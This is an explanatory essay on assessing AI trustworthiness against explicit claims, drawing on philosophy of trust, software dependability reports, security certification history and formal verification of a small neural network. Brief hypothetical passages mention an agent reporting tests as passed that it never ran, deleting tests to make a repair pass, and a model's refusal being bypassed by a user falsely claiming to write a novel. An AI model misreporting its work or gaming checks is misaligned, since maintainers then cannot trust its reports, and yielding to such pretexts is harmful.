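# Trustworthiness of AI Systems as an Evidence-Based Assessment Against Explicit Claims

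## What is the difference between trusting a system and its being trustworthy?

The trustworthiness of an AI system is its ability to do what somebody claims it can do, under the conditions specified in the claim. Trust is the attitude of a person who relies on the system and accepts the harm that its failure could do. Because trust belongs to the person and trustworthiness to the system, either can exist without the other. Philosophers make the same distinction for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes trust as an attitude towards those we hope will be trustworthy, and trustworthiness as a property.

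Researchers can learn whether people trust a system by asking them or watching what they do. To learn whether the system is trustworthy, somebody has to examine it, starting from a claim that a named system has a named property, to a stated degree, under stated conditions. A capability claim is about what the system can or cannot do, and how well, while a constraint claim is about what it will not do. Evidence is anything that gives a reason to believe or doubt the claim. It may be a proof, a test or an expert review. A proof, also called formal verification, shows mathematically that a model of the system meets a precise description of how the system should behave. In a test, somebody runs the system on chosen inputs and records the results. An expert review is the reasoned judgement of qualified people who have studied the system, its evidence or the argument built on that evidence.

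An imaginary company sells a software-maintenance agent, a program built around a language model that reads bug reports, edits the customer's code and submits each repair to a human engineer. The company claims that the agent never writes to a file outside the folder the customer has assigned to it, that it repairs at least nine in ten defects of a certain kind, and that its repairs leave the code as easy to maintain as before. A proof suits the claim about files, because the claim covers every possible run and the component that controls access is small enough to model mathematically. The claim about defects is about a rate, so it calls for a test. Nobody has a formula for ease of maintenance, so experienced engineers will have to read the changes and judge.

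Suppose the customer's engineers like the agent so much that they have merged its repairs for months without reading them. This is excellent evidence that they trust it. It is evidence about the company's three claims only to the extent that the engineers would have noticed a failure, which is hard to do without reading the repairs.

### Placing trust well

The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long objected to the idea that institutions need more trust. In her half of a British Academy briefing note, O'Neill and Bardrick (2017), *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency*, she calls it foolish to aim simply for more trust. The sensible aim is "well placed trust and well placed mistrust", which requires first judging whether someone is honest in their claims and commitments, competent at the relevant tasks, and reliable in both. The judgement concerns a particular matter. In a 2013 talk, *What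 would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill mentions friends who are competent and honest but so forgetful that she would not trust them to post a letter, and others who are confident about things they cannot do.

In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a 2009 lecture, O'Neill argued that opinion polls about trust are a poor guide to who is trustworthy. In one British poll of 2007, 90% of respondents said that they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, and 18% said so of journalists. She argued that such figures record attitudes towards a type of person. Unlike a judgement about a particular doctor or journalist, such an attitude can depart from the evidence without being considered refuted. Large numbers of people can also be wrong, she said, despite the advertiser's line that 50,000 buyers of a biscuit cannot be. Direct evidence of trustworthiness is much harder to get than evidence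 of trust, because untrustworthy people have to hide what they are for their deception to work.

O'Neill was speaking of people and institutions, but competence and reliability also apply easily to software. The maintenance agent is competent if it can repair the defects and reliable if it does so consistently. Honesty is harder to apply. Part of it belongs to the company, whose published figures may not match its results. The other part concerns the agent's summary of each repair. If the summary lists tests as passed when the agent never ran them, it will mislead the engineer, whether or not anyone would call a program dishonest. Both parts can be stated as claims that someone can check.

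She also warns about transparency, which she takes to mean only putting content in the public domain. Readers with little time or knowledge cannot use much of that content. A 400-page test report that only its authors can follow may be good evidence of trustworthiness and still give a customer no basis for deciding whether to rely on the product.

### Trustworthy to a contract

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) define the distinction for machine learning. They use the term "contract", or C, for whatever a user counts on. A model is trustworthy to C if it is capable of maintaining C. A person trusts the model to C if she perceives it as trustworthy to C and accepts vulnerability to its actions. If she sees no risk, there is no trust. The contract may be explicit or implicit and may concern any useful behaviour, so a claim is in effect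 a written contract.

Their best illustration is a classifier that answers yes-or-no questions no better than a coin toss. Suppose it scores loan applicants and is right more often about some groups than others, and an explanation of its workings shows the user which groups these are. Its overall accuracy is unchanged, but the user can now anticipate where it will be right. The model may then be trustworthy to a narrow contract about those groups, even though it is useless as a general source of correct answers. Whether a model is trustworthy therefore can't be judged until someone specifies the contract, C.

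Trust and trustworthiness vary independently, so there are four combinations. The examples of misplaced trust and misplaced mistrust below come from O'Neill. The other two adapt Robert Hoffman's remark about his own word processor, as quoted by Jacovi and colleagues.

| | Trustworthy in the matter | Not trustworthy in the matter |
|---|---|---|
| **People trust** | A writer uses a word processor for simple documents, and it handles them well. | Investors entrusted billions to the fraudster Bernie Madoff. |
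| **People do not trust** | Some parents refused the MMR vaccine and exposed children to measles, the greater risk. | The same writer keeps long documents full of images away from the same program, which crashes on them. |

Trusting a system more than it deserves leads to misuse, and trusting it less than it deserves leads to disuse. The writer's distrust avoids both problems, because he knows where the imperfect program fails and can therefore still benefit from it. Jacovi and colleagues think developers should want their users to have this kind of distrust.

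A person may also trust a good system for a bad reason. For example, a user might trust a model because its interface looks polished. Large budgets tend to buy both polished interfaces and accurate models, so she will often be right. But she would still trust the model if someone made it worse and left the interface alone. Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted only if the model's trustworthiness causes it, meaning that changing the trustworthiness could, at least in theory, change the trust. They turn this into an experiment in which researchers measure users' trust, then handicap the model, improve it or replace it with an oracle that is always right, and then measure trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how far the original trust was warranted.

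An experimenter might lower the maintenance agent's repair rate from nine in ten to six in ten without telling the engineers, while leaving its tidy summaries unchanged. If the engineers kept merging as freely as before, their trust did not depend on the repair rate.

However, the experiment can make warranted trust look unwarranted. Suppose an engineer trusts the agent to stay in its folder because she knows of a proof. If an experimenter secretly swaps in a faulty access component, her trust will not change for weeks because the fault rarely shows, so it will look unwarranted by the experiment's measure. It may still be warranted by the definition, because the faulty component would have failed the proof and she would have heard about it. When trust rests on an assessment, the experimenter has to repeat the assessment after tampering with the system, or the result will understate how warranted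 the trust is.

Jacovi and colleagues distinguish intrinsic trust, which a user gains by understanding a model's reasoning and finding it sound, from extrinsic trust, which she gains from the model's test results, its behaviour in use, or an expert's opinion. They describe extrinsic trust as "in essence, trust in the evaluation scheme". Most trust in AI systems probably has to be of this kind. They also observe that the expert who examines a model need not trust it, because she may have nothing at stake. A system's trustworthiness can therefore be assessed without anyone trusting it.

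### What measurements of trust measure

Researchers commonly measure trust in an AI system by giving people a questionnaire or by observing how much they rely on the system. The questionnaire typically asks how strongly they agree with statements about the system. To measure reliance, researchers may, for instance, count how often a participant's final answer matches the machine's. Some look instead at monitoring, on the idea that people who trust a system check it less.

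None of these measures shows whether the system is trustworthy. Suppose that participants adopt an assistant's answer in 95 cases out of 100. The reliance score is the same whether the assistant was right in 95 of those cases or in 60. Reliance is also an imperfect measure of trust, because people sometimes rely on what they distrust when they have no alternative. Jacovi and colleagues point out that a questionnaire asking participants whether they trust the model measures neither trust nor trustworthiness if the task is trivial and mistakes have no bad consequences. They went through the datasets of ERASER, a benchmark for explanations of language models, and found only two or three that demanded real effort from a human reader and in which errors would have real consequences. One consists of scientific articles averaging about 4,700 tokens (word fragments), from which the reader has to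 infer whether a medical treatment worked.

Experiments have shown that trust and trustworthiness can diverge. Jacovi and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Marzyeh Ghassemi and others in which an interface could raise doctors' confidence in a clinical tool without significantly raising the doctors' accuracy. They also cite work by Harmanpreet Kaur and others, who found that even data scientists, who had some mathematical understanding of the models, were prone to unwarranted trust. Both studies predate present-day AI agents, and neither gives a rate that can be applied to them. They still show why it is useful to record confidence and accuracy separately, since anyone who measures only confidence will miss a change that raises it without improving accuracy.

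In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) reviewed papers published between 2018 and 2025 at AIES and FAccT, the two main conferences on AI ethics. They found 241 papers that used the word "trustworthiness", excluded six extended abstracts, and kept the 43 that engaged seriously with the concept. Across these they report a "problematic conflation" of trust, a psychological state, with the properties of a system that would justify it. Several papers recorded technical measures such as precision (the share of a model's positive answers that are correct). Others used questionnaires or measured reliance, and the reviewers found little theory connecting these to the technical measures.

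Of the 43 papers, 34 had no explicit procedure for verifying or validating what they said about trustworthiness. (Mehrotra and colleagues write "nearly half" in their discussion, but their own count gives about four in five.) Among the remaining nine, five used surveys, two used studies with domain experts and one combined interviews with a survey, so even these papers mostly checked their claims by asking people. The papers also covered transparency more often than reliability or safety. Transparency comes up in 21 of them, and reliability and safety in three each.

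Two ethics conferences are a narrow sample, and a review of safety engineering journals might give quite different results. Still, one would expect the distinction to be familiar at these conferences, and the paper by Jacovi and colleagues is among the 43.

### Untrustworthy, or only unassessed?

Definitions of trustworthiness differ in how much they depend on evidence. For Jacovi and colleagues, a model that can maintain the contract is trustworthy, whether or not anyone has checked. ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), a vocabulary for information technology, defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way", and notes that verifiability includes measurability and demonstration by objective evidence. Security engineers sometimes go further and call a system trustworthy only if sufficient evidence supports its makers' claims of trustworthiness.

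The three definitions differ on whether a system that nobody has examined is trustworthy. Suppose the maintenance agent does repair nine defects in ten, but no one has tested it. Under the first definition it is trustworthy, though no one knows it. Under the ISO/IEC wording it probably still qualifies, because "verifiable" most naturally means that someone could verify it, and the agent could be tested. Under the strict engineering definition it is not yet trustworthy.

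That last verdict is odd because it implies that if the company tested the agent and then lost every record of the results, the agent would stop being trustworthy without any change to its code. This treats trustworthiness as a licence rather than an ability. The strict definition rightly aims to deny the seller the benefit of the doubt, but a rule against relying on a system in important matters without adequate evidence for the claim would achieve the same thing. The rule also lets us keep "unassessed" separate from "untrustworthy", which matters because a system that has failed a test needs repair or withdrawal, while an untested one needs a test. Treating an untested system as if it had failed risks the mistake that the parents made about the vaccine.

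The word "expectations" in the ISO/IEC wording creates a different problem. If an advertising campaign raised customers' expectations of the agent, the agent would become less trustworthy by this definition without any change in its behavior. Stakeholders may also expect incompatible things. A stated claim, by contrast, changes only when somebody restates it. The ISO/IEC wording does correctly reflect that some promises cannot be checked. If the company promised that no repair would cause anybody any trouble in the next twenty years, the promise might turn out true, but no customer could use it today as a reason to rely on the agent.

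### Three objections

Many philosophers of trust would say that "trust" is the wrong word for machines. A person who relies on an alarm clock may be disappointed when it breaks, but only someone who trusted can be betrayed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this contrast to Annette Baier, and much of the later debate has been about what must be added to reliance to make it trust. Karen Jones, in the draft *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, looks for the answer in the one being counted on. On her definition, B is trustworthy with respect to A in a domain if B is competent in that domain and would take the fact that A is counting on her as a compelling reason to act. Rivers and clocks can be reliable, but they cannot treat someone's reliance as a reason. Jones also rejects the thinner view that anyone likely enough to get the job done is trustworthy. She argues that if fear, habit,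 vanity and kindness all qualify, the trustworthy have nothing in common and the concept explains nothing.

Jacovi and colleagues reply that people do attribute intentions to AI systems, so "reliance" is too weak a word for what users feel. This may show that users' attitudes resemble trust, but believing that a program has intentions does not give it any. A better reply starts from Katherine Hawley's account, also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, on which behaving in accordance with one's commitment is enough for trustworthiness, whatever the motive. The maintenance agent may have made no commitment, but the company has, in its three claims, and the agent's behaviour either accords with them or does not. The thin concept is also charged with explaining nothing, but an assessor is not trying to explain cooperation between people. She wants to know whether to expect a certain performance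 under certain conditions, and for that purpose it is enough that trustworthy systems all perform as claimed.

Motives can still matter for predicting behavior. Jones observes that someone who keeps their word out of fear will stop once the threat of punishment is gone. An assessor of software can check for the same difference without determining motives, by specifying the conditions and asking whether the agent stays within its limits when no one is monitoring it.

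The assessment does not change if a philosopher prefers to call all this "reliability with respect to claims", but part of the objection remains whichever term is used. A colleague who responds to being counted on will often cover needs that no one mentioned, because she can see what the other person depends on. A finding that a system fulfils its claims covers only what those claims state. People also sometimes become trustworthy because someone trusts them, as when parents lend a teenager the car in the hope of encouraging responsibility, whereas the engineers' confidence will not improve the agent's repair rate.

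Another worry is that trustworthiness is relative to a person and a domain, as Jones's definition makes explicit. Jacovi and colleagues describe a medical model that does well on samples like those in its training data and badly on samples with rarer features. An engineer who reads every repair before merging it can safely use an agent that would be unsafe for a novice who merges everything. People can also face different risks from the same system. With a credit-scoring system, the loan officer risks a borrower's default, while the applicant risks an undeserved refusal.

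All of this is true, and a well-made claim can account for it by including the kind of sample, the skill of the user and the person who bears the harm in its conditions. Whether the claim holds then has the same answer for everybody, including people to whom the answer is of no use. Similarly, a medicine can be safe for adults and dangerous for infants without its safety being a matter of opinion. Assessors do have to give up the unqualified verdict that a system is trustworthy.

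The strongest objection concerns power. Mehrotra and colleagues conclude that those with the power to define trustworthiness shape what the word means, and that the literature mostly leaves open who sets the criteria and whose harms count. They doubt that sellers will volunteer signs of their products' weaknesses, since doing so would reduce sales. Technical choices can also settle the outcome. No system can satisfy every formal measure of fairness, as Jacovi and colleagues note, so whoever picks the measure may already have determined the verdict.

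Explicit claims help with part of this. They state the choice of measure openly, so outsiders can dispute it. Once a claim is fixed, such as a repair rate of nine in ten, the company no longer controls whether it is true. But the company still decides what to make claims about. Its three claims about the maintenance agent do not cover whether the agent copies customers' passwords into its logs, and all three could be true even if it did so every day. Evidence cannot correct this omission, because it bears only on claims that someone has made. The correction has to come from people with a stake in the result, such as customers and regulators, who can insist that the company answer a question it did not choose.

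## Why must trustworthiness be assessed against explicit claims?

Suppose the company advertises its maintenance agent as "safe and reliable". An assessor cannot check this because she does not know which harms the company has in mind, how often the agent may fail and still count as reliable, or whether the claim covers leaving it running overnight unattended. Whatever she finds, the company can reply that it meant something else.

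Engineers argued for replacing words like "trustworthy" with explicit claims before today's language models existed. *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a report by a committee of the US National Research Council, examines how anyone could know that software is fit for uses such as medicine and aviation. It uses the term "dependability", an "ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted", which is close to trustworthiness. The report argues that with unlimited money a developer might make every property of a system highly dependable, but nobody can afford this for a system of any complexity, so developers put more effort into some properties than others. A user can rely on the system only if she knows which properties got the effort, so she learns very little from being told that the whole system is dependable.

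Drivers expect all-round dependability from cars without seeing a list of properties because, the committee argues, everybody already knows what a car is for. Few drivers would complain if theirs failed in deep water. Users have no such shared understanding of a large program that performs many complex functions in a changing environment or, especially, of an agent that will attempt almost any task they type.

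Without explicit claims, the National Research Council adds, nobody can clearly determine what counts as a failure, so nobody is accountable for one. The lack of claims also harms the market, because sellers gain little by providing quality that buyers cannot observe before they buy, and overall quality can decline. Software vendors at the time of the report promised almost nothing in their licences. Google offered "no warranties whatsoever" for its services, and Microsoft warranted for 90 days that its software would perform substantially as the accompanying materials described.

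The committee asks for explicit claims, evidence and expertise. The evidence has to form an argument that outsiders can review for at most a tenth of what it cost to construct. Developers need expertise because the committee lets them choose their methods. Many certification schemes instead prescribe a process. The avionics standard DO-178, for example, requires a particular form of testing for the most critical software. The committee worries that producers will follow such a standard and then claim dependability without direct evidence about the product. A regulator who does not prescribe the process has to check the result, so she must know what result the developer claims.

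### The parts of a claim

The National Research Council says that a developer stating a claim should name the property, say how much people will depend on it, and list the environmental assumptions (the conditions outside the system that must hold for the claim to be true).

The degree of dependence may be a probability of failure each time someone calls on the system, a failure rate per hour, or an average time between failures. It usually differs between properties. A rail signal that wrongly shows "stop" only delays a train, and the committee suggests that one such error in 10,000 hours might be tolerable. A wrong "go" could kill people, so the tolerable rate is one in 100 million hours. On a railway with 10,000 signals, these rates would produce about one wrong "stop" an hour and one wrong "go" every fourteen months.

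A single rate for all wrong signals would almost completely hide false "go" signals, which are the dangerous error. If they became a hundred times more frequent, the combined rate would rise by only about 1%.

Assumptions about a system's environment can change the meaning of a number just as much. The committee describes a protection system for an industrial plant that fails at most once in a thousand demands and is assumed to face no more than ten demands a year, which implies about one failure a century. If the plant made 200 demands a year, the same system would fail about once every five years while still meeting its stated figure. In a real case, guidance software that was dependable in the Ariane 4 rocket failed catastrophically in the Ariane 5, where the assumptions about its surroundings no longer held.

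The environment can include people. If a claim holds only when they act in a certain way, the committee wants the evidence to include an estimate of how likely they are to do so. A claim that the maintenance agent is safe because an engineer reads every change is therefore partly a claim about what the engineer will do. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other AI systems that act physically, ties every trustworthiness claim to a particular configuration, range of tasks, environment and "authority structure", which covers, for example, who may interrupt the machine.

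### A specification can hold while the requirement fails

A requirement is an effect in the world that the people affected by a system care about. A specification describes precisely how the system should behave at its own inputs and outputs. The National Research Council takes this distinction from the software engineer Michael Jackson and illustrates it with traffic lights. The requirement is that cars do not collide. The software can only receive signals from sensors and send signals to lamps, so meeting its specification prevents collisions only if the lamps respond correctly and drivers stop at red.

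An assessor therefore needs two arguments. The first shows that the program meets its specification. It concerns only the software, so in principle a machine can check it. The second shows that the specification and the environmental assumptions together guarantee the requirement. This argument depends on facts about lamps and drivers, which people who know the domain have to confirm.

In September 1993 an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy winds. It aquaplaned for nine seconds before the software enabled reverse thrust, then ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. By the committee's account the crash killed a pilot and seriously injured 53 other people. The reasoning behind the reverse-thrust system comes down to three statements:

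- Requirement: the software blocks reverse thrust only while the aircraft is in the air.
- Specification: the software blocks reverse thrust unless both the left and the right landing gear are under compression.
- Assumption: an aircraft whose landing gears are not both under compression is in the air.

The requirement follows from the specification and the assumption together. At Warsaw the software met its specification flawlessly, but the assumption that lack of landing-gear compression always means flight was false, because the aircraft was skimming along a wet runway. The committee states the converse, that flight always means lack of compression, which was not what failed. Testing against the specification could not have exposed the problem. The official investigation blamed the crew for not abandoning the landing, although its recommendations noted the software's deficiencies, so the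 accident is weak evidence about what software alone can cause. It does prove that software can conform perfectly to its specification while the requirement fails.

The maintenance agent has the same gap between requirement and specification. The customer requires that the agent's work leave her other files unchanged. The component that controls access can enforce only the specification that it refuses any write by the agent outside the assigned directory (folder). Suppose the agent edits a script inside the directory, and that night the customer's build server, which has wider permissions, runs the script and deletes a shared configuration file. The file is lost even though the agent wrote only inside the directory. To conclude from the specification that the requirement is met, the company must also assume that no program with wider permissions runs what the agent has written.

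### What would refute a claim?

If no observation could count against a claim, an assessor has nothing to look for. What counts against it depends on its kind.

| Kind of claim | Example | What refutes it | What leaves it standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can do X | The agent can repair a memory leak. | Thorough attempts that all fail, and then only provisionally | A single failure |
| Cannot do X | The agent cannot write a working computer virus. | One success, by any method that the stated conditions allow | Any number of failures |
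| Will not do X | The agent will not delete a test in order to make a repair pass. | One occasion, under the stated conditions, on which it does so | Proof that it is able to |
| Stays within limit L | The agent spends no more than an hour on a ticket. | One measurement above the limit | A reading taken outside the stated conditions |

Most useful claims about what a system can do include a rate, so a single success or failure cannot show whether they are true. The same applies to claims that set a limit on a rate. One false "go" signal should alarm the railway, but it does not refute a claim that such signals occur at most once in 100 million hours.

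People easily confuse "cannot" with "will not". Suppose a model declines to write a program that steals passwords, then writes one when a user falsely says it is for a novel. The claim that the model cannot write such programs was already false before the user asked. The claim that it will not write them is false only if the stated conditions include users who lie about their purpose. A claim of inability therefore depends heavily on elicitation, the effort made to draw out the model's best performance, while a claim about what the model will not do depends more on who will use it and how.

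### Three claims about one agent

The company's earlier claims, about staying in its folder, repairing nine defects in ten and keeping the code easy to maintain, were an improvement on "safe and reliable". They still named no version of the agent, and they described the defects only as being of a certain kind. Suppose the company now fixes the version and commits itself to these:

- Claim A: the agent correctly resolves at least 80% of a named class of tickets.
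- Claim B: it never writes outside its assigned directory.
- Claim C: its change summaries omit nothing that a maintainer needs in order to approve the change.

A ticket is an entry in the customer's list of reported problems, and a maintainer is an engineer responsible for the code. The company has lowered its figure from 90% to 80%, as people tend to do when they have to defend a number. It has also replaced its promise about ease of maintenance, which might take years to judge, with one about the summaries that a busy maintainer relies on.

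"Reliable" has become Claim A, and "safe" has become Claims B and C. A low enough success rate on a fair sample of tickets would refute Claim A, and a single write elsewhere would refute Claim B. A summary that left out a fact the maintainer needed for her decision would refute Claim C. People can disagree about what she needed, so Claim C, unlike the other two, requires expert judgement.

Each claim also depends on assumptions. The customer's tickets have to belong to the named class, the operating system has to enforce the access component's refusals, and the maintainer has to know the code well enough to understand a complete summary. Claim B is about the whole agent. The language model inside it may well try to write elsewhere, but the claim stays true as long as the access component stops it.

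The claims name a version because an update may change whether they are true. In *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Ferrario (2025) argues on philosophical grounds that an AI system remains the same system through change only if it keeps the same function, is subject to the same trustworthiness criteria and maintains a compatible level of trustworthiness. By that standard, the updated agent must be assessed before anyone can know whether it is still the same system, so a version number is the safer label.

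Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, classify claims differently. They reviewed 112 studies related to safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe, and sorted the claims by what makes the system safe:

- An assertion-based claim states directly that a system is acceptably safe for some purpose, or at least as safe as some other system.
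- A constrained claim holds only within stated limits, such as text-only inputs from authorised employees. One variety adds that the system will stop or hand over to a human when it leaves those limits.
- A capability-limited claim attributes safety to something the system cannot do. The limit may come from outside the model, as when a system can run only approved tools, or from the model itself, as when it has no persistent goals.

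Claim B is capability-limited, and the limit comes from outside the model. Claims A and C are harder to place, Claim A because it is mainly about usefulness. This is a minor problem, since Lee and colleagues let their categories overlap. A more serious problem is that they count trained refusals as inherent limits, along with inability. A model that refuses still has the ability, and the user who claims to be writing a novel may get past the refusal. An assessor who uses their scheme should ask separately whether a capability-limited claim means that the model cannot do something or that it is trained to refuse.

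Lee and colleagues also sort evidence into seven families: formal verification, expert judgement, empirical evidence from tests and user studies, comparisons with other systems, records from real use, calculations from risk models, and mechanistic evidence, which explains a model's behaviour by what happens inside it. Of the company's earlier claims, Claim A suits a test, Claim B a proof and Claim C expert judgement.

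Their review suggests that researchers often leave out the degree of dependence. Many studies argue that a system is no worse than some baseline without setting a numerical threshold or saying how well anyone has checked the baseline. Claiming that a system is "at least as safe as the previous version" means little if nobody assessed the previous version. At most a tenth of the studies link claims to monitoring after deployment. Many of the studies are research proposals, so these figures describe what researchers write about safety cases better than they describe what companies do.

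### Governments and vendors as authors of claims

Governments have assessed computer systems against written claims since 1983, when the US Department of Defense published its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book. It graded systems that might hold classified information, from division D, for those that failed to qualify for anything higher, up through classes C1, C2, B1, B2, B3 and A1. A C2 system had to make individual users accountable through logins and keep an audit trail. A B1 system also had to attach security labels to some of its data and use them to control access. The department wrote the claims, and a vendor could choose only which class to aim for.

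Each class combined what a system did with how thoroughly it was checked. A1 required the same functions as B3, but also formal design and verification. A buyer who wanted C2's modest functions with A1's strong evidence had no class to ask for.

The Common Criteria, ratified as an international standard in 1999, separate a product's requirements from the thoroughness of its evaluation. A protection profile lists requirements for a type of product, such as operating systems. The vendor's Security Target states what the evaluators will assess in a particular product. An Evaluation Assurance Level from 1 to 7 indicates how thorough the evaluation was. In *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, the operating-systems researcher Jonathan Shapiro explains why the level is useless without the requirements. If a customer needs software that paints the screen black, a high rating for a program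 that very reliably paints it red will not help.

Shapiro was writing about Windows 2000, whose certificate is the usual example of one based on convenient assumptions. Microsoft (2002) announced the certificate in October 2002 and said it covered the "broadest set of real-world scenarios" of any operating system so far. Microsoft's *Windows 2000 Security Target* (2002) contained the claims, and evaluators from the contractor SAIC found that the product met them at level 4. One of the claims was that Windows 2000 conformed to a particular protection profile. As Shapiro quotes it, that profile assumed a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" and was not intended to protect against determined, well-funded attackers.

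Microsoft's *Administering Windows 2000 Security* lists other assumptions of this kind, including that administrators are neither careless nor hostile and that the machines are kept in controlled premises. The Register (2002) singled out the assumption that any system Windows communicates with is under the same management and follows the same security policy, which an office connected to the internet could hardly satisfy. Shapiro's plain-English version was to stay off the internet, avoid e-mail and install software only from developers one could trust completely.

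In the National Research Council's account of the evaluation process, a contractor hired by the vendor typically reviews the source code, and the evaluators review test results and may look for weaknesses by trying to break in. Shapiro therefore went too far when he wrote that a level 4 evaluation need not examine the software at all. A critic also pointed out that the profile elsewhere describes an environment with a "moderate level of risk". Shapiro (2002) answered in *Windows 2000 declared secure* that "moderate" reflected a kind of grade inflation among the people who write such criteria. Microsoft's *Overview* of the certification lists features evaluated beyond the profile, including file encryption, and warns that certified products may still have vulnerabilities.

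The documents only partly support the claim, for which people often cite this case, that vendors choose benign assumptions. Microsoft chose to seek the certificate and decided how to advertise it, but it did not invent the assumptions about administrators and premises. Its guide attributes them to a US government profile, the Information Systems Security Organization's *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999). Shapiro concedes that this was the most complete standard profile then available for operating systems.

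Vendors can often exclude troublesome features from the configuration that evaluators examine, according to the National Research Council. The choice of which property to assess also matters. The council's committee observes that the Common Criteria assess whether security features are present and correct, not whether a product can resist attack. It calls certification in software security "a dismal failure" because new vulnerabilities appeared daily.

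The standard reply is that people other than the vendor can set the claims. Under the Common Criteria, users and government agencies can write protection profiles. A customer of the maintenance agent could define the class of tickets in Claim A from her own records of the past year. If the company chose the class instead, it might pick mostly spelling mistakes in error messages, which would make the claim true but nearly worthless.

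This reply is right but incomplete, because it depends on someone independent writing the protection profiles. Jarvis (2004), in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, notes that the profiles are optional, demand much time and effort from independent groups, and had not been adopted as widely as their supporters probably expected. Even when a public body wrote the profile used for Windows, its assumptions did not fit an ordinary office. Having someone other than the vendor write the profile removes one motive for easy claims, but a buyer still has to compare the assumptions with her own situation.

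She can do so at least when the assumptions are explicit. Shapiro and The Register could criticise the certificate in detail because they could read its assumptions. If Microsoft had only called the product secure, they would have had no stated assumptions to quote.

### Harms that nobody made a claim about

A US soldier in Afghanistan was using a handheld satellite receiver to set the coordinates for an air strike when he saw that the battery was low. He changed the battery and pressed "Fire". The receiver was designed to reset its coordinates to its own position after a battery change, and the strike reportedly killed three soldiers. The National Research Council attributes the error to a failure to consider the larger system when choosing the safety properties. No stated property ruled out sending the receiver's own location as the target.

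The committee thinks that hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways a system could cause harm, should have found this. It would then have been easy to write the missing claim that the software sends no target closer than a stated safe distance. Other harms are harder to find because they arise between systems. In intensive care, a dozen or more devices may be attached to one patient, each designed to stabilise one measurement, such as heart rate or breathing, without accounting for the others. Each device could meet its own claims while the patient did worse overall than she should.

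The search for an AI system's hazards will always be incomplete. Traditional safety cases rely on a full list of hazards before a system goes into operation. Lee and colleagues call such a list infeasible for AI, because people discover new capabilities and risks only through tests that resemble deployment.

The wording of a claim can make up for some of this. Claim B permits writing in only one place, so it covers files that nobody thought to protect, whereas a list of forbidden directories would cover only those listed. For the same reason, a claim that an agent can run only approved tools is better than a claim that it will not run certain dangerous ones. The agent could still satisfy Claim B while logging the customers' passwords inside its assigned directory.

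Committing to a general goal as well as specific claims can help in such cases. The National Research Council recommends that the people with a stake in a system first agree on general goals, such as that a device must not harm people, and that developers then derive specific claims from them. Such a goal is too vague to test by itself, but it is useful once something has gone wrong. Suppose the customer's contract includes the goal that the agent must not expose her data. When the passwords turn up in the log, the company cannot defend itself by saying that Claims A, B and C are all true, because the claims were supposed to secure the goal and a necessary one was missing.

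## What can formal verification prove about an AI system?

A proof can cover every input to a system, whereas a test covers only the inputs someone chose. But the proof is about a mathematical description of the system, so how useful it is to a customer depends on how well that description matches the product they bought.

To verify the permission checker, the component that controls the maintenance agent's access to files, an engineer first writes the specification: whenever the checker permits a write, the file that changes lies inside the assigned directory. She then models the checker as a function that takes a request and the current state of the file system and returns "permit" or "refuse", and adds rules for how a permitted write changes that state. Next she proves that the model meets the specification, usually by showing that the property holds at the start and that no single step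 can break it. Every run, however long, is a sequence of such steps, so the property holds in all of them. Finally, a proof assistant such as Lean checks each inference against the rules of logic. The part of Lean that does the checking is small enough for people to examine, and if it is sound, any proof it accepts is valid, whoever or whatever wrote it.

Wing (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, writes the question as E, M ⊨ P: in the environment E, does the model M of the program have the property P? The symbol ⊨ stands for the logic and the tools that do the checking. A proof can fall short in any of these parts. P may leave out something the customer cares about, M may differ from the program that actually runs, the tools may contain bugs, and the assumptions in E may be false, as they were for the landing on a wet runway at Warsaw.

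For a learned model, Wing replaces E with D, a description of the data the model will encounter in use, such as a probability distribution. Nobody has seen those data yet, so whoever writes D must make an assumption about how they resemble the training data. P often changes too. A property of ordinary software is usually either true or false of each run, whereas a fairness property, for example, is a statement about expected values.

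### A network small enough to check by hand

A neural network is a large arithmetic expression, so in principle people can prove theorems about it. In the most common design, each unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the sum if it is positive, or zero if it is not. Engineers call this operation ReLU. Here is a network with two inputs, two such units and one output:

- h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)
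- h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)
- y = h1 + h2

Suppose that x1 and x2 each lie between 0 and 1, and that the specification requires y never to exceed 1.2.

The method that needs the least computation tracks the range of each quantity through the network. Since x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, h1 lies between 0 and 1. The same goes for h2, so y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the specification, because the method ignores that both units share x2. In fact, h1 reaches 1 only when x2 is 0, and h2 reaches 1 only when x2 is 1, so they can't both reach 1 at once.

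Bounding max(0, z) with a straight line gives a tighter limit on y. When z is between −1 and 1, max(0, z) is at most (z + 1)/2, so h1 is at most (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 and h2 is at most (x1 + x2)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x2 and gives y ≤ x1 + 1/2. Since x1 is at most 1, y ≤ 1.5, which is still not tight enough.

The exact method considers each unit as either on (passing on a positive sum) or off:

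| h1 | h2 | y equals | Largest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 | 0 |
| on | off | x1 − x2 | 1 |
| off | on | x1 + x2 − 1 | 1 |
| on | on | 2·x1 − 1 | 1 |

These cases cover everything, so y never exceeds 1, and the specification holds with room to spare.

All three methods are sound, meaning they never certify a bound that the network can exceed. The range and straight-line methods are incomplete because they can fail to prove a true property. The case split is complete because it either proves the property or finds a counterexample. If the specification had been y ≤ 0.9, it would have found x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, where y is 1.

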